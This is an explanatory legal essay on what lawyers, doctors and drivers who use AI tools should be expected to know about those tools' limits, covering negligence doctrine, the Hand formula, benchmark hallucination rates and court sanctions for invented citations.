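# What users of AI systems are expected to know about the systems' limits, in medicine, law and driving

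## How the law decides what a person should have known

People often act on output from artificial intelligence (AI) systems without checking it. If the output is wrong and someone is harmed, a court or regulator may have to decide what the user should have known about the system's limits, which can be much more than the user did know. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is what a person in fact knew, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a person because a reasonable person in their position would have had it.

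A lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents and file a brief citing a decision that no court ever issued. (This is a hallucination, meaning false content that a language model presents as fact.) A radiologist might check a chest scan that an AI tool has passed as clear and also miss a small tumour, which then grows for another year. A driver might look down at a phone while the car steers itself, and the car might hit someone at a junction. Each of them may truthfully say, "I didn't know it could do that," but a court will also ask whether a reasonable lawyer, radiologist or driver would have known.

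The rules for deciding what a person should have known come mostly from the law of negligence. For American law, a convenient summary is the Restatement (Second) of Torts, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It is binding only where a court has adopted it, but courts have adopted a lot of it. *Appendix* (Steenson and Wahlund, 2011) tabulates how Minnesota judges had treated each section, from outright adoption to a mention in a dissent.

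### Negligence and the reasonable person

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty to avoid injuring them, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that they suffered harm. The radiologist owed this duty to the patient, and breached it if they read the scan less carefully than a competent radiologist would have. The patient must then show that a careful reading would have caught the tumour and that the year's delay made the outcome worse.

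Knowledge matters most at the second step. Under section 284 of the Restatement, an act is negligent if the actor "as a reasonable man should recognize" that it carries an unreasonable risk to someone else. Carelessness therefore depends on which risks a person should have seen. Steenson and Wahlund list section 284 among the sections that Minnesota courts cite with approval. Good intentions do not excuse carelessness. Wisconsin's standard jury instruction, which appears in CALI's open textbook chapter *Negligence*, covers a person who does harm "without intending to".

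The law measures a person's conduct against the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, not against that person's own best effort. English judges settled this in 1837, in Vaughan v. Menlove. A landowner had stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages. When people warned him that the stack might catch fire, he replied that he would chance it, and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that the jury should ask only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The court refused, reasoning that judgment varies endlessly from person to person and such a test would be no rule at all. Section 283 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, keeps this rule, holding everyone except children to the standard of a reasonable man under like circumstances. The exception for children has limits. In Dellwo v. Pearson (1961), the Minnesota Supreme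 Court held a child driving a motorboat to the adult standard, reasoning that such machines call for a single standard whoever is at the controls.

Two rules raise the standard. Under section 299A, anyone who practises a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have. Under section 289, people who know more than an ordinary person must use what they know. So a court compares a radiologist who skipped the training on a new tool with colleagues who attended it. An engineer who designs driver-assistance software must use that knowledge even on a weekend drive, although other motorists aren't expected to have it. No matching rule lowers the standard for an adult who is merely slow or inattentive.

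A legislature or regulator may already have made a rule that sets the standard of care (the conduct required of a person in a given role), so judges and juries do not always have to work it out themselves. If the court adopts the rule as the standard, an unexcused breach of it is negligence in itself. Under section 288A, a person has an excuse if they neither knew nor should have known of the circumstances that required compliance.

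### Knowing, having reason to know, and being someone who should know

In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily have "actual knowledge" of information in disclosures that he receives but does not read. He must in fact have become aware of it. Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012 and sued in 2015 over how the company had invested retirement money. The statute gave claimants three years to sue from the day they had actual knowledge of the breach, and otherwise six. Intel had sent notices about the investments, and its records showed that Sulyma had repeatedly visited the website that held many of them, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing them. Justice Alito's opinion contrasted actual knowledge with constructive knowledge, which the law sometimes attributes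 to someone who fails to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned.

The result depended on the word "actual" in one pensions statute. An ordinary negligence claim does not require actual knowledge, so failing to read a notice can count against a person.

Section 12 of the Restatement distinguishes a weaker form of constructive knowledge, "reason to know", from a stronger one, "should know". The Supreme Court of Virginia's decision in *Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp. v. Watson* (1992) depended partly on this distinction. Wilbert Watson, a shipyard worker, had died of a cancer caused by asbestos insulation. The manufacturer objected that the jury had seen laboratory reports on the product's dangers without proof that the company ever received them or should have known of them. In Virginia a manufacturer must warn only if it knows or has reason to know of the danger, so the court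 had to decide what "reason to know" meant.

A person has *reason to know* a fact when they already have information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it, or would act as if it were true. They don't have to investigate. If they are more intelligent than most people, the test uses their own intelligence. A person *should know* a fact when someone of reasonable prudence would have found it out while performing a duty to another person. In this case they have a duty to investigate, and ignorance that results from not doing so is no defence.

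The lawyer in the earlier example has actual knowledge if a colleague told her last week that the chatbot invents cases and she remembers it. She has reason to know if she twice failed to find decisions the chatbot had given her and blamed her own typing, because she could have inferred the problem from those failures. If she has never used the tool and has heard nothing about it, she has neither actual knowledge nor reason to know. She may still be someone who should know, because she owes her client a check that would have exposed the problem.

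All three opening examples fall on this more demanding side, because the user owes care to a client, a patient or the people on the road. Under section 289, whether a person should have recognised a risk depends on the attention, memory, knowledge and judgment of a reasonable person, plus any greater powers the actor has. Under section 290, everyone must know at least the qualities and habits of people, animals and things that are common knowledge at the time and in the community, along with the laws and general customs likely to affect how others behave. According to a comment to section 302, in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), if such knowledge would lead a reasonable person to see some behaviour as normal, the actor has to anticipate it and provide against it.

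The test changes somewhat when the injured person is the user. A defendant may argue that the user was careless for their own safety (contributory negligence) or knowingly took the risk (assumption of risk). According to a comment in *Restatement Second of Torts 496A Assumption of Risk*, the test for contributory negligence is objective, and the injured person is held to the knowledge and judgment of the standard reasonable man. The test for assumption of risk is subjective, and the defendant has to show that the injured person understood the danger. A driver who did not understand that the car could fail to detect a stationary lorry has not assumed that risk, but a jury may still find that he should have understood it.

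### Where attributed knowledge comes from

The law treats some facts as so widely known that no adult can claim ignorance of them. The classic example is *Delair v. McAdoo*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1936. McAdoo was overtaking Delair when his tyre burst and his car swerved into Delair's. Witnesses said the tyre had worn through to the fabric. McAdoo argued, among other things, that Delair should have called an expert to prove that such a tyre was dangerous. The court held that any ordinary person knows this, whether or not they own a car, and that a driver could not escape liability by saying he did not. "He must know," it said. The court also reasoned that Pennsylvania had more than a million cars and trucks, about two for every three families, and that the rule had to be rigid if so many people were to drive machines that could kill in a fraction of a second.

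The argument from numbers and danger applies easily to software that millions of people use, but the argument from familiarity applies less well because the software's errors are harder to see. Anyone could see the fabric of McAdoo's tyre, whereas a fabricated citation looks like a real one and a missed tumour looks like healthy lung. Section 290 also ties common knowledge to a time and a community, so what users are expected to know can change within a few years. A lawyer who was fooled by a chatbot in its first months on the market had a better excuse than one who is fooled today, after years of publicity.

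A professional must know what the profession normally knows, including things the public has never heard of. A physician, unlike a patient, should understand that a test with a low error rate can still give mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. American judges have sometimes refused to let a trade set its own standard, although section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which refers to what members normally know, would seem to excuse ignorance shared by a whole profession. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried one. The court reasoned that a trade may lag behind what prudence requires. Courts could likewise hold professionals liable when their whole profession has failed to learn how a new tool goes wrong.

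An instruction explains how to use a product, and a warning also describes the harm that may follow if the user does otherwise. A user who reads either one has actual knowledge of it. If the user never reads it, a court can still treat the user as knowing its contents if a reasonable person in that position would have read it. Whether a reasonable person would have done so is often open to argument. Sulyma's notices, for example, were on a website that he had to visit after receiving an e-mail, and some of them referred him to further documents. A sentence on page ninety of a manual is a weaker basis for constructive knowledge than a message on the screen at the moment of use.

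A written rule does not by itself settle whether someone took reasonable care. Steenson and Wahlund summarise a 1987 case in which an inspector fell from a ladder that was unsecured, in breach of a federal safety manual. The trial judge had told the jury that an unexcused violation of the manual was negligence in itself. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found this to be an error, because the manual was not a statute or an ordinance. A software maker's user guide, which no public body has approved, should carry no more weight than the manual did, but it would still be useful evidence of what a careful user would have known.

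Someone who has seen a system fail has information that a newcomer lacks. In *Funkhouser v. Ford Motor Company* (2013), a case about a manufacturer, the Supreme Court of Virginia took a strict view of how similar the earlier failure must be. A three-year-old girl died after fire broke out in her family's parked Ford Windstar, with the engine off and no key in the ignition. Her father offered evidence of seven earlier Windstar fires to show that Ford had reason to know of the danger. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The earlier fires had happened in much the same circumstances, but nobody could show that they had the same or a similar cause, and some might have resulted from arson or later repairs. The father argued that a similar danger should be enough in a failure-to-warn case. The court replied that this would mean inferring that the fires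 had similar causes because their effects were similar.

The ruling concerns what a jury may hear about a manufacturer, and a court need not apply it to a user. If a court did, its logic would favour AI users in some cases. A radiologist who knows that a tool misses hairline fractures may not have learned anything about how it handles lung nodules. Even developers often cannot say why a model made a particular mistake, so it will be hard to prove that two mistakes had the same cause. But a user does not need to understand a fault to be wary of it. Someone who has found two invented citations has reason to check the third, and it would be odd for a court to require a technical explanation of the errors before expecting that check.

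The output may contain its own evidence of error. A cited case may not appear in any legal database, or a tool may report a clear scan for a patient who is coughing blood. A car may drift over the lane marking twice in a minute. These signs matter more than the other sources in one respect, because they appear when the user is making a decision and can still act on them.

### The duty to inquire

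Once such a sign appears, the question is no longer whether to check at all, because a reasonable person with that information would become suspicious and investigate. Lawyers sometimes stretch the word "actual" to cover this state. FindLaw's *Knowledge*, a legal dictionary entry, gives a second meaning of "actual knowledge" as awareness of information that would cause a reasonable person to inquire further. The entry lists notice of a work injury and notice of a bankruptcy as cases where this awareness can substitute for actual notice. The Supreme Court read the phrase more narrowly in the pensions statute in Sulyma's case, so its meaning depends on which rule applies.

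The judges in Delair's case limited the duty to inquire to a reasonable inspection. A driver is responsible for everything that such an inspection would have shown, and an owner who inspects properly and finds nothing is not at fault. The same limit should protect users of AI, since nobody has to discover a defect that careful checking would have missed. How much checking is reasonable depends on how the burden of checking compares with the risk. The limit also affects causation. A lawyer who skips a one-minute search of a legal database has little room to argue that it would have made no difference, because the search will almost certainly reveal that a decision does not exist. A second look at a faint shadow on a scan, however, might well have led to the same mistake.

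The inquiry must also be able to reveal the error. Asking a chatbot whether a case it has just supplied is real does not meet that test, because both answers come from the same source.

Wilful blindness means avoiding looking because you suspect what you will find, and courts treat it as close to actual knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In Sulyma's case, the justices expressly left room for a defendant to argue wilful blindness. It is much harder to prove than a failure to inquire, which requires only that the user had grounds for suspicion, even if they suspected nothing. A busy professional who clicks through an alert out of habit has probably only been careless.

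### Reasonable reliance

The law does not expect people to check everything. Reliance on information is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same position would have acted on it without further checking. Courts have developed this idea most fully in claims for negligent misrepresentation, in which someone loses money by trusting careless information. Under section 552 of the Restatement, a person who supplies false information in the course of business, to guide others in their business dealings, is liable for the resulting loss if the supplier failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the recipient's reliance was "justifiable". Under section 552A, a recipient who was negligent in relying on the information recovers nothing, although some states now divide the loss.

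Much of the case law concerns company auditors, because many people read an audit report and most of them are strangers to the auditor. In the Massachusetts decision in *Economic Harm*, Nycal said it had relied on KPMG's audit of Gulf Resources' 1990 accounts when it agreed to buy Gulf shares in 1991. Gulf went into bankruptcy in 1993 and the shares became worthless. The court considered three tests. The narrowest protects only clients and those in a relationship close to a contract, and the widest protects any reader the auditor could have foreseen. The court chose the Restatement's test, which is between the two, and Nycal lost because KPMG had not known of the purchase. The California Supreme Court took a similar position in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). It held that an auditor owes no general duty of care to people other than the client, but may be liable for negligent misstatements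 to those who rely on the report in a transaction the auditor meant to influence.

The same mistake in a document may support one reader's claim and not another's, depending on who is relying on the document and for what purpose. The reader's own knowledge matters too. Lexplug's *Grant Thornton LLP v. Prospect High Income Fund* summarises a Texas case in which the court held that an investor's reliance on an audit was not justifiable when the investor was aware of serious "red flags" about the company's finances. The duty to inquire therefore also applies to the person who lost money.

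An investor who sues an auditor is asking for compensation, whereas the lawyer, the radiologist and the driver are more often defending themselves, and the person who was hurt may never have seen the AI system's output. Even so, the two considerations apply well here. A chatbot's summary of a court decision may be good enough for a reader who is curious about the news, and a tenant might reasonably use it to decide whether to ring a solicitor. A lawyer who puts it in a brief is using it to tell a judge what the law is, and judges have punished lawyers for doing so without checking it. The summary is equally accurate in each case, but the lawyer has the training and the means to check it, and a court and a client depend on the result.

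### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence instead of checking for oneself, complicates all of this. Research on it began with aircraft cockpits and industrial plants, where computers had taken over most of the routine work and left people to watch. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about process control, pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hard parts and tedious monitoring, while lack of practice weakens the skills needed for a sudden intervention. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in their work on pilots and automated cockpit aids. They described two kinds of error. A person can follow a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The lawyer's citation is an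 example of the first kind, and the radiologist's missed tumour is an example of the second.

The fact that many people trust machines too much does not excuse a person who does so, because the reasonable person is a standard of conduct, not an average of how people behave. But the comment to section 302 requires people to know the "habits and propensities of human beings", and this tendency, which researchers have documented for decades, seems to be one of them. On that reading, a hospital that installs a scan reader or a company that sells a self-steering car should know that its users will come to trust the machine too much, and should plan for it.

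## Which limits a user can know about, and how much checking they call for

People can guard against a machine's errors only if they know something about them, and how much they can know depends on the kind of limit. Some limits are general, such as the tendency of all language models to hallucinate. Others belong to a task or a setting. A chatbot's training data may end before a law changed, a tool that reads scans may have been trained on too few patients of one age or sex, and a car's steering system may work well only on motorways. But a user who knows that a tool is wrong one time in fifty usually still can't tell which answer is wrong.

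The law can treat almost anyone as knowing the general limits of AI systems, and it can treat people as knowing the task-specific limits if their work requires them to find out. When an error is hidden, the most a court can ask of a user is a check that would have caught it.

### Hallucination as common knowledge

Few adults who use chatbots can now claim they haven't heard that chatbots make things up, and lawyers have even less excuse. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that attorneys in the early sanctions cases said they were "unaware" that AI could fabricate information, and argues that ethics guidance since 2024 has greatly weakened that defence.

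But a user who knows only that AI makes mistakes has little idea how much to check, because measured error rates run from almost zero to well over half. The newest figures for law come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law with questions from decided court cases and counted the cited statute sections that did not exist. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of the 4,940 sections it cited (0.02%), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented about 0.2% of theirs, and GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, invented 14.9%. Real citations do not guarantee a good answer. Even with a search tool, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.55 out of 10 on the marking scheme that Thai bar examiners use.

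Hallucination rates are much higher on harder questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models with deliberately difficult questions over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode had a hallucination rate of 33.5% on legal cases and 74.0% on medical guidelines. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 44.8% and 85.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced those models since February, so these rates illustrate the effect of difficulty but are not estimates for current models.

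### Limits that belong to a task or a setting

The same model can be safe for one job and unsafe for another. In its ordinary mode, GPT-5.2 had a 72.7% hallucination rate on *HalluHard*'s medical guidelines. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested what models could find in data they were given. Only 2.86% of GPT-5.2's findings from hospital records were unsupported by those records, and its average over three datasets was 0.95%. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how they count errors, but a gap this wide must come in good part from the difference in task. A doctor who pastes in a patient's notes and asks for a summary runs a much smaller risk than one who asks the same model what the guidelines recommend.

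Web search helps unevenly. In *HalluHard* it cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but GPT-5.2's thinking mode did slightly worse on legal cases with search (35.6%) than without (33.5%). Commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search their own databases and write an answer from what they find. A preregistered 2025 evaluation by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), found that such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. The products have changed since, but *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that the problem persists and that its size depends on the type of legal question. Outside law, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep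 Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems with search fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

An AI system can also get a legal question wrong by using the wrong version of a statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a Thai case from 2014 in which a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given today's text wrongly answered that the sister would be paid, but it reached the court's result when given the text in force in 2014. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. A lawyer knows the date of her case and that statutes change, so it is fair to expect her to ask which version the tool is using.

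In medicine, the error rate can depend on the specialty. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports an average hallucination score for Claude 4.5 Sonnet of 0.142 on radiology cases and 0.060 on neurology cases. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 0.098 and 0.048. A neurologist's good experience with either model would be poor evidence that it works well in radiology. Doctors who use a model in only one specialty cannot discover this difference themselves, so they depend on published measurements.

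### Errors that look like correct answers

Demir tested what a model does when the right answer is missing. Each model read 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's holding (what that court decided) cut out. It had to pick the missing holding from a list or choose "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding for 38% of these passages, GPT-6 Luna for 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 81%. A lawyer reading the output would see a real holding from a real case, with nothing to show that it was the wrong one.

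Checking that a case exists does not show whether it supports the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at that stage of the case. In a public tracker of AI hallucinations, 933 of 2,203 court matters involved a real authority that did not support the point.

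Another AI system can help find errors, but it can miss some and raise false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that about six in ten of its warnings were mistaken.

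Medical errors can be just as hard to see. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), models transcribed Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 made up an average of 2.95 details per run, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.06 and Claude Opus 5 3.69. When a field on the prescription was blank, Claude Opus 5 left it blank 79% of the time and otherwise filled something in. A pharmacist could notice the added entry by checking the original prescription, but not from the typed version alone. *HalluCXR* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of about 71% on chest X-rays for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it detected errors by crude keyword matching, and newer models have replaced both.

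### Knowledge that goes out of date

An update can remove a weakness or bring one back. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. Early models made up about 25% of them. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. A lawyer who had tested GPT-4o carefully and therefore trusted GPT-5.1 would have faced about five times the error rate. The Thai figures suggest that the strongest models have since improved a great deal, although they cover statutes, not cases.

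Changes meant to improve a system can also make it worse in ways users may not notice. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model with extra training on Thai legal text, with its base model. The base model looked up the law an average of 2.9 times per question, while the legal version never did and scored lower as a result. A firm that switched to the legal version because of its name would have lost the base model's most important feature, looking up the law.

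Published tests offer limited protection because the tools change faster than the studies appear. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls each study a "snapshot" of particular tools on particular tasks. In the law of constructive knowledge, a user's past experience with a product therefore counts for less after each update. A careful professional who hears that the model has changed should probably go back to checking as if the tool were new.

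Checking becomes harder as tools improve. A lawyer who checks 20 citations a week from a tool with a 2% error rate will find an invented one about every two and a half weeks. At 0.2% she will find about two a year, and at the rate of one in 4,940 she will wait nearly five years. Each week without an error gives her a reason to relax, and automation bias adds to this, so she is more likely to miss the rare error. The errors also become harder to spot. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited lesser-known ones that take longer to verify.

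### The burden, the probability and the loss

Negligence law has long dealt with how much checking a known error rate calls for, and the usual answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a tug's crew readjusted the mooring lines of barges in a crowded harbour. One barge, the Anna C, broke loose and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The man who should have been aboard had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank.

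Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for his absence. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand noted that a breakaway is more likely in a storm or a busy harbour. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. It blamed the owner only for the sinking, which a person aboard could have prevented by calling for help, and not for the breakaway, since the tug's crew would have ignored that person's protests.

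The formula applies readily to a legal brief. Suppose a chatbot drafts one with 20 citations, that each has a 2% chance of being invented, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are real is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one invention. If the rate falls to 0.2%, the chance is about 4%. (Real errors probably cluster in briefs on obscure points, so fewer briefs would contain any, but the bad ones would contain several.)

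In an illustrative case, looking up a citation takes a minute of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so B is $100 for the brief. Filing an invented case costs $10,000, counting the fine, the time of the judge and the other side, and the harm to the client. P × L is about $3,300 at a 2% error rate and about $390 at 0.2%. Both are well above $100, so the lawyer would still have a duty to look up the citations if the error rate fell tenfold. At these prices, the duty would end at about one invention in 2,000 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate on Thai statutes is already lower than that.

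Even so, a lawyer who uses such a model should keep checking. She has no reason to assume that a rate found for Thai statutes holds for the case law of her own state. She also has to open each case to find out whether it supports her argument, and models get that wrong more often than they invent cases. Checking is getting easier, because software can look up 20 citations in seconds, and a precaution that takes so little effort is called for even when the risk is very small. Judges who punish lawyers for invented citations treat checking as part of the job.

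Demir's score for legal AI includes a similar trade-off, counting each wrong citation as k times as bad as an unnecessary human review. If the two are equally bad, a cheap model that returns only probabilities does nearly as well alone as anything else. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person. Demir knows of no study that measures k in legal research, and it is unlikely to be the same for a person drafting a first motion and a firm filing an appeal.

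### Why a positive and a negative result deserve different reliance

A single error rate can mislead a user when a tool gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check scans of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The tool is 90% sensitive, so it flags 90 of the 100. It is also 90% specific, so it clears 90% of the 9,900 healthy patients and wrongly flags the other 990.

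| Tool's result | Disease | No disease | Total | Share of results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 92% |
| Negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.1% |

The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong. A doctor told only that the tool is "90% accurate" might trust both results equally, and so trust the positives far too much. A positive result here justifies further checks but is a very poor reason to start treatment.

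Users can rely much more on the negative result, but Hand's formula still applies to it. Finding the 10 missed patients would require rereading 8,920 scans. At an illustrative $20 a scan, and if the second reading caught every case, each patient found would cost nearly $18,000, compared with $240 for each true case among the positives. A court might think $18,000 too much for a disease that another scan would catch next year, but well worth spending for an aggressive cancer.

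How far a doctor can rely on a result depends on the patient as well as the tool. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the same tool's false discovery rate drops to about 21%, while its false omission rate rises to about 4.5%, forty times the earlier rate. A doctor who relies on a clear result for a patient who is coughing blood is therefore using the wrong error rate, because that patient is not comparable to the 10,000.

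Two legal AI tools can make different kinds of errors. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Half of the "yes" answers from Westlaw's AI survey tool were wrong, compared with 31% for Lexis+ AI. But Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions that existed, while Westlaw's tool missed 9%. The published figures imply that about one in seven of Westlaw's "no" answers was wrong, and nearly two in five of Lexis's. A careful user would therefore check Westlaw's "yes" answers first and Lexis's "no" answers first.

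However, the researchers' answer key came from government lawyers who had overlooked some provisions. Correcting for this raised the accuracy of the researchers' own tool from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial products, so some of the answers marked wrong may be right. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to condense the background information for each question.

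### Selbst's objection

Hand's test assumes that the user has some precaution to take. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, doubts that this is always so. Selbst distinguishes two sorts of AI. The cameras in a self-steering car copy a human ability, and anyone watching can see whether the car has recognised a bus. A tool that helps people make decisions is often used because it looks for patterns that no human can see. If such a tool suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor has missed, the doctor has no principled way to decide whether to believe it. When the tool is wrong, the first sign may be an injury to the patient. With a personalised treatment, even an injury may not show that the tool was wrong, because nobody knows how the patient would have fared otherwise.

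Selbst argues that negligence makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, it cannot be unreasonable to miss an undetectable error later. A court must hold the user liable either for every such error, which is strict liability, or for none. Selbst expects courts to choose no liability. People injured by the tool would then regularly go without compensation, even if the tool reduced the number of injuries overall.

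Selbst argues that knowing these tools err at some rate is not enough to make a user responsible for a particular error. A user who cannot tell whether a particular choice will do harm cannot prevent it, so holding them responsible because of the general error rate would amount to strict liability. He concedes much of the opposing argument, that this general knowledge is enough to require checking. He accepts that a wrong diagnosis is a foreseeable kind of harm, that the patient is a foreseeable victim, and that the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen.

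Hand's barge case suggests that this answer goes too far. The owner of the Anna C had to keep someone aboard because the barge might break loose, even though nobody knew that it would that afternoon. Negligence law routinely bases duties on such probabilities. The case also shows where Selbst is right, since the court blamed the owner only for the loss that a man on board could have prevented. Hand's formula needs one more term to reflect this. If a check would catch a share *c* of the errors, it is required when B < *c* × P × L. Looking up a citation catches nearly every invented case, so *c* is close to 1 and the brief with a 2% error rate justifies up to $3,300 of checking. If the lookup caught only one error in fifty, the same brief would justify $66, less than the $100 that the check costs.

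The reply therefore holds for a lawyer who files invented cases and for a pharmacist who could compare a transcription with the original prescription. Selbst wrote about medicine, finance, data security and driving before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots have since given people many outputs whose individual errors are unpredictable but easy to check for. His argument still holds for a treatment recommendation that goes beyond the doctor's own knowledge. Reading scans falls between these cases, because the radiologist can look for the tumour but may not see it.

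Some hidden errors may become easier to recognise. Selbst describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they had sought help early and received emergency care. Doctors could spot the mistake because the model's builders had made its workings readable, but they could not have judged a link between pneumonia and, say, skin cancer. He adds that staff at Duke's hospitals developed a sense of when to question a sepsis-detection tool. A second model can also help identify doubtful answers. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of holding only if a cheap decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

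Selbst nevertheless doubted that courts would learn fast enough, because companies keep their error data secret, the tools behave differently in each setting, and the technology changes quickly. Public benchmarks have since weakened the point about secrecy, but the one about speed looks stronger now than in 2020. Other scholars are more hopeful. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, accepts that opaque systems strain the law but considers tort doctrine flexible enough to handle them, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to adapt negligence law step by step.

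Two further proposals focus on the maker rather than the user. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* treats opacity as the result of developers' design choices and would relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of people injured by autonomous AI agents. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an algorithm negligent if it causes injuries at a higher rate than all humans and machines doing the same activity, taken together. Under that test, no one has to have foreseen a particular error, but the test applies only to the algorithm and doesn't settle what the doctor should have done.

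When no check at the moment of use would work, the question is whether the decision to use the tool for that purpose was made with care. Selbst accepts this, and discusses a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price that would make the duty of care stricter as the risk rises. Under it, a doctor could follow a suggestion for extra monitoring without any special testing of the tool. A recommendation for a powerful drug would require prior validation, and no tool's advice could ever justify giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman.

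## Lawyers and people representing themselves in court

Using AI in court filings has probably led to more rulings on what AI users should know than any other use of the technology. The evidence is easy to get, because the user signs the document, the judge reads it, and anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a cited case exists. Judges punish the filing itself, so nobody has to prove an injury, as a patient or a pedestrian would.

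### How a filing makes its signer answerable

In American federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Lawyers and people representing themselves must sign each paper they file. By filing it, or relying on it later in court, they certify that, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", evidence supports their facts and their legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. This applies even if the document doesn't state it.

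A judge who doubts a filing usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain why the court should not punish them. Judge Tiffany Cartwright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington issued a thorough one in *LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc* (2026). She listed the errors in each filing and gave the plaintiff's lawyer three weeks to reply in a sworn declaration. The lawyer had to identify every false citation, explain how the errors came about, and name any AI program she had used. An opponent can also ask for sanctions, but must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing.

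The judge then decides whether the inquiry was reasonable and, if it was not, what sanction to impose. The sanction may be no more than is needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the Hennepin County District Court applied Minnesota's version of the rule to a lawyer who had given an AI program some cases he had researched himself, expecting a brief that cited them. The brief cited several cases that did not exist, and he filed it without checking it. He had practised for decades without an ethical violation, was working for free, and had recently suffered a personal hardship. Judge Laurie Miller believed his remorse and thought a large fine would not deter anyone further. She fined him $1,000, ordered him to give five talks to lawyers or students on the dangers of AI, and referred him to the state's disciplinary board.

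Rule 11 does not govern appeals, but appeals judges can punish much the same conduct in other ways. They can discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar, penalise frivolous appeals, and use their general power to punish abuse of the courts.

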